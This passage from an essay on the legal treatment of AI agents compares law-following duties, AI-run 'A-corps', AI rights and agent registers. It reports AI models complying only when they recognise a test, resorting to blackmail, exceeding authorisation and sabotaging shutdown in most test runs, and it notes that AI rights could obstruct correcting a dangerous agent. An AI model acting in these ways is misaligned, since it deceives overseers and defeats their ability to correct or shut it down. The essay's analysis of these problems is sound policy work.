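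**The law must first recognise that an AI agent can break it.** Existing law imposes duties only on persons. An AI agent, like an animal, has no legal duties, so an instruction to "follow the law" strictly requires nothing of it. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) considers two solutions. The law could impose real duties on agents, or it could use a fiction and ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law.

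O'Keefe prefers real duties, mainly because agents may come to act in ways that no human could. A jury would struggle to imagine a person who holds hundreds of conversations at once, erases her own memory and delegates work to copies of herself. The fiction that the agent is a person also fails for laws written only for AI. No human could break a limit on how many copies an agent may make of itself, for example.

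These are good reasons to expect the fiction to eventually stop working, but it works well enough for the invoice agent. A clerk who knowingly disguised a payment to the director's brother would be breaking the law. A regulator could require developers to build agents that refuse to do what would be a crime for a clerk, without creating a new legal category.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts the legal half of the proposal. Spanish law already has "entities without legal personality", such as investment funds and associations of flat owners, which have their own tax numbers and assets and can be sued. Britain's authorised unit trusts are similar.

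Hernandez Delgado's doubts concern the technical half. She cites experiments in which models behaved well because they recognised a test, and others in which they resorted to blackmail despite explicit prohibitions. An agent could learn "performative compliance", obeying the law only while somebody is checking. She also argues that an agent that follows the letter of the law may exploit loopholes, while one that follows its spirit has to judge what the law is for. That judgement brings back the disagreements about values that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid.

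O'Keefe and colleagues concede that agents will not follow the law by default. The first criticism is a serious objection to approving an agent once and then trusting it, but it is not a reason to prefer another training target, because it applies to any behaviour a developer tries to train in. Later evidence supports the criticism, since models have become better at recognising tests and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at staying within what it was authorised to do. Hernandez Delgado's remedies include continued monitoring after release and a test of legal compliance designed to catch agents that obey the law only in some settings.

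### A company run by AI

Arbel and colleagues accept all three premises but propose giving legal status to an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, rather than to the agent itself. Humans would own the A-corp and AIs would run it. Like any company, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

1. A human owner registers the A-corp. A public register records the owner's name and a public key, which anyone can use to check the company's signature.
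2. The owner gives a managing AI the matching private key, a secret code that signs the company's actions.
3. The managing AI issues limited keys to other AIs. One might be able to read network settings, while another could spend up to $100.
4. A bank or supplier checks each signature, and the limits attached to it, before it deals with the agent.
5. If the A-corp does harm, the victim sues it and a court can seize its assets. The owner can lose what he invested. A court could make him pay more in cases such as fraud, or if he gave the company too little money for the risks it took.

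Every action signed with a valid key counts as the A-corp's own, so it could not argue in its defence that one of its AIs had exceeded its instructions.

The register connects each action to a human, but making penalties reach the right AI is harder. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that Anna is always blamed for what Betty does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. A penalty works only if it reaches whatever has the goal, and nobody knows how to draw a boundary around that entity when it is a shifting group of copies and helpers.

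The A-corp, a company managed by AIs, is supposed to make the AIs themselves decide which of them act together as one actor. An agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal is, so a managing AI has a reason to share its key to the company's money only with AIs that would spend the money the same way. If it chooses badly, the company loses its money, cannot pay for computing power and stops operating. The surviving companies should be those whose AIs have compatible goals, and these companies would respond to fines much as ordinary companies do.

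This assumes a degree of prudence that agents have not always shown. The agent in Anthropic's first vending trial managed a small shop's money and lost some of it. Better models should do better, but if the mechanism works partly by letting badly run companies fail, their creditors will lose money.

Limited liability is a more immediate concern. At present the manufacturer owes the packaging supplier the full £7,200. If the agent's own company had ordered the packaging, the supplier could normally collect only what that company had. Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability partly as an incentive for owners to register their agents, and would accept stricter rules if experience showed a need for them. But they also think the law will eventually have to make registration compulsory, so it seems odd to encourage it by letting owners pay less for the harm their agents do.

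### Rights for AI, and laws against them

Two of those authors, Salib and Goldstein (2026), go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, arguing that AIs should themselves be able to make contracts, hold property and sue people who injure them. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they explain that they have future systems in mind, which could cause a catastrophe without any human intermediary.

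Their argument concerns human safety. They think that under present law, humans and powerful AIs would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Here is a simple version with made-up payoffs, listing the humans' first.

| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
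| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI holds back, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AI, so both attack and end up with 1.

Now suppose the law lets humans and the AI trade, and that future trade is worth 2 to each side if neither attacks. Peace is then worth 5, while attacking a peaceful partner brings only 4. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first, which brings 1, than by holding back, which brings 0. Trade therefore makes peace stable once both sides trust each other, but it does not create that trust. It also helps only while humans can offer something the AI could not more easily get or make for itself.

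Critics might also worry that a dangerous AI could behave well until it had collected enough resources to do harm. Arbel and colleagues discuss this objection to A-corps. They reply that a dangerous AI would seek resources anyway, and that a court can at least see and seize those it holds legally. The objection applies at least as strongly to AIs that own property outright.

Gervais and Nay think personhood is a crude way to regulate AI agents. It could let the people in control shift blame to the machine, and a system that can turn into a "different" person at will is hard to hold to any obligation. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons". Gervais and Nay, citing another analysis, say the idea failed because nobody had made clear which rights and duties the status would include.

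Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. A 2022 Idaho law denies it to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah prohibited its government bodies from recognising AI, plants, land and bodies of water, among other things, as persons. The Idaho and Utah lists suggest that legislators were also thinking about legal rights for rivers and other parts of nature.

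The bans would block Salib and Goldstein's proposal in those states. They do not affect the first two positions, and probably do not prevent a legislature from imposing duties on agents without giving them rights. An A-corp might also be lawful, because the company is the legal person and the AI only runs it. Gervais and Nay note that the law of several states already allows an AI to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. A state could therefore refuse to recognise an AI as a legal person but still let it control a company. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would prevent this by also barring AI from managing companies.

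### Copies, updates and empty pockets

Rules about agents are particularly hard to apply in three situations: when one of a thousand working copies of the same agent breaks a rule, when an update has changed the agent without notice, and when the agent has nothing to lose. The table shows who would bear the duty in the first two situations and what a penalty could achieve in the third.

| Position | A thousand copies | A silent update | No assets |
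|---|---|---|---|
| Software, or attribution without status | The companies behind the copy | The same companies as before | The companies pay |
| Legal actor | One actor or a thousand; nobody has decided | Unclear whether it is still the same actor | Nothing to fine; a regulator could have it switched off |
| A-corp | The A-corp whose key signed the action | The same A-corp, under an altered manager | The victim gets what the A-corp has, with exceptions |
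| Personhood with rights | Possibly a thousand persons | Unclear whether it is still the same person | Nothing to collect until the agent has earned something |

Suppose the scaffold developer runs five copies of the invoice agent for each of its 200 customers, and one copy pays a fraudster. If the developer has to pay damages, it has a reason to add a rule to the scaffold that protects all 1,000 copies.

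Whether the law treats the copies as one actor or many, the useful remedy is to repair the software they share, which is a job for the developer or the provider. If each copy is a separate legal actor, switching off the one that made the payment leaves the other 999 with the same weakness. If they are all one actor, switching it off stops the work of 200 companies over a single payment. O'Keefe recognises that courts may need new doctrine on when copies count as the same actor.

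Switching off a copy may not work as a penalty. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which an older OpenAI model, o3, sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt included a statement that the computer held their only copy. If shutdown is a weaker threat when other copies survive, losing one copy in a thousand may deter very little.

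The A-corp handles copies better, because nobody needs to count them inside one company. It helps less when the copies are in different companies. If each of the 200 customers registered its own A-corp, all 200 A-corps would have the same fault, but a judgment against one could not be collected from the others.

Suppose one version of the agent pays the fraudster, and the provider has replaced it without notice by the time the supplier complains. Punishing the new version would not affect the old one, and the new version may not have the fault. The companies behind the agent still exist and have its records. Gervais and Nay would let a court draw conclusions against a company that controlled a system but cannot reconstruct what the system did, which would give companies a reason to record each version.

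The problem is worst for rules that require approval in advance. If a regulator certifies an agent in January, the certified weights may no longer be in use by March. Hernandez Delgado suggests that any material retraining could trigger a new review, as a change to an investment fund can under existing rules. But this would miss a silent update unless somebody told the regulator.

An A-corp continues to exist when its AI manager changes, so the supplier always has somebody to sue. But the A-corp would pay the penalty, and the provider that altered the manager would lose nothing unless the A-corp could sue the provider. The manufacturer already has this problem, and the A-corp would add another company to the chain.

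If legal personhood let an agent sue people who injured it, a court might have to decide whether an unwanted update counted as an injury. Recognising such a claim could make it harder to correct a dangerous agent.

An actor with few assets has less financial reason to take precautions. Suppose a safeguard costs £500 a year and prevents a 10% yearly chance of losing £7,200. The expected loss is £720 a year, so a company that would have to pay the full loss should buy the safeguard. An A-corp with only £1,000 can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is £100 a year and the safeguard is not worth buying. The same would be true of an agent that was a legal person with £1,000.

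Minimum capital or compulsory insurance would fix this, as long as the amount matched the harm the agent could do. Hernandez Delgado suggests setting aside a fund for each agent, such as a prepaid computing budget, from which a court could take fines. Whoever pays into the fund would bear the loss, so for today's agents, a fine on the agent is an indirect fine on its owner. The fine could do more only if the agent changed its behaviour to protect the fund, which nobody has yet shown in ordinary work.

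A company that is responsible for an agent can also run out of money, but giving the agent a new legal status would not solve that problem.

### Registers and identifiers

A government could register agents without treating them as legal persons, as it does with cars, which have number plates and entries in a public register. The invoice agent's entry might list its deployer, its scaffold developer, the snapshot it runs on, its spending limit and the name of somebody who can switch it off.

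The register that Arbel and colleagues propose for A-corps would work without the A-corps. A registered agent would sign each request with its key, and the bank would check in a fraction of a second that the key was valid and covered the payment. An agent with permission to spend up to $10,000 by the end of the year could not spend $11,000, or spend anything in January. Web browsers already use similar signatures to check that a site is genuine. The record need not reveal the owner to everybody. A shop can accept a card without knowing much about the customer, because the bank that issued the card knows who she is and a court can order the bank to identify her.

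In the invoice case, a register would not have stopped the agent from accepting the forged email, and every payment was within the agent's limits. But if the provider had been required to register a hash of the model and file a new one whenever the weights changed, the manufacturer could have found the date of the silent update in minutes, and might have been alerted the day it happened. In the home network story, even an identifying number on each agent would have helped the man, because investigators could have traced the decision to an owner after the agents were gone.

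Arbel and colleagues think identifiers that only connect agents to people will not be enough, since they give the agent no reason to behave. That is true, but tracing agents to people does not depend on untested assumptions about how agents respond to penalties. Most of the other proposals also need it. For example, a court cannot attribute an agent's conduct to a company until it knows which company was using the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest identifiers that confirm an agent has passed a test of obedience to the law.

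A register also has drawbacks. Every business that deals with agents would have to check them against it, and a system that recorded each request could reveal a great deal about who trades with whom. A government could begin with areas such as finance and healthcare, where mistakes do the most damage, and exempt low-risk agents, such as those that sort holiday photographs.

Voluntary registration would miss the agents that matter most. Arbel and colleagues point out that a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check its credentials, and that some customers prefer not to ask. They would require agents that take significant actions to register, and require businesses to check that they have. A business that failed to check would face penalties, which could include joint liability. A criminal running an open-weights model on his own computer would still not register it. The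 rule could affect his agent only when it needed a bank, a shop or rented computing power, and only if those businesses turned away unregistered agents.
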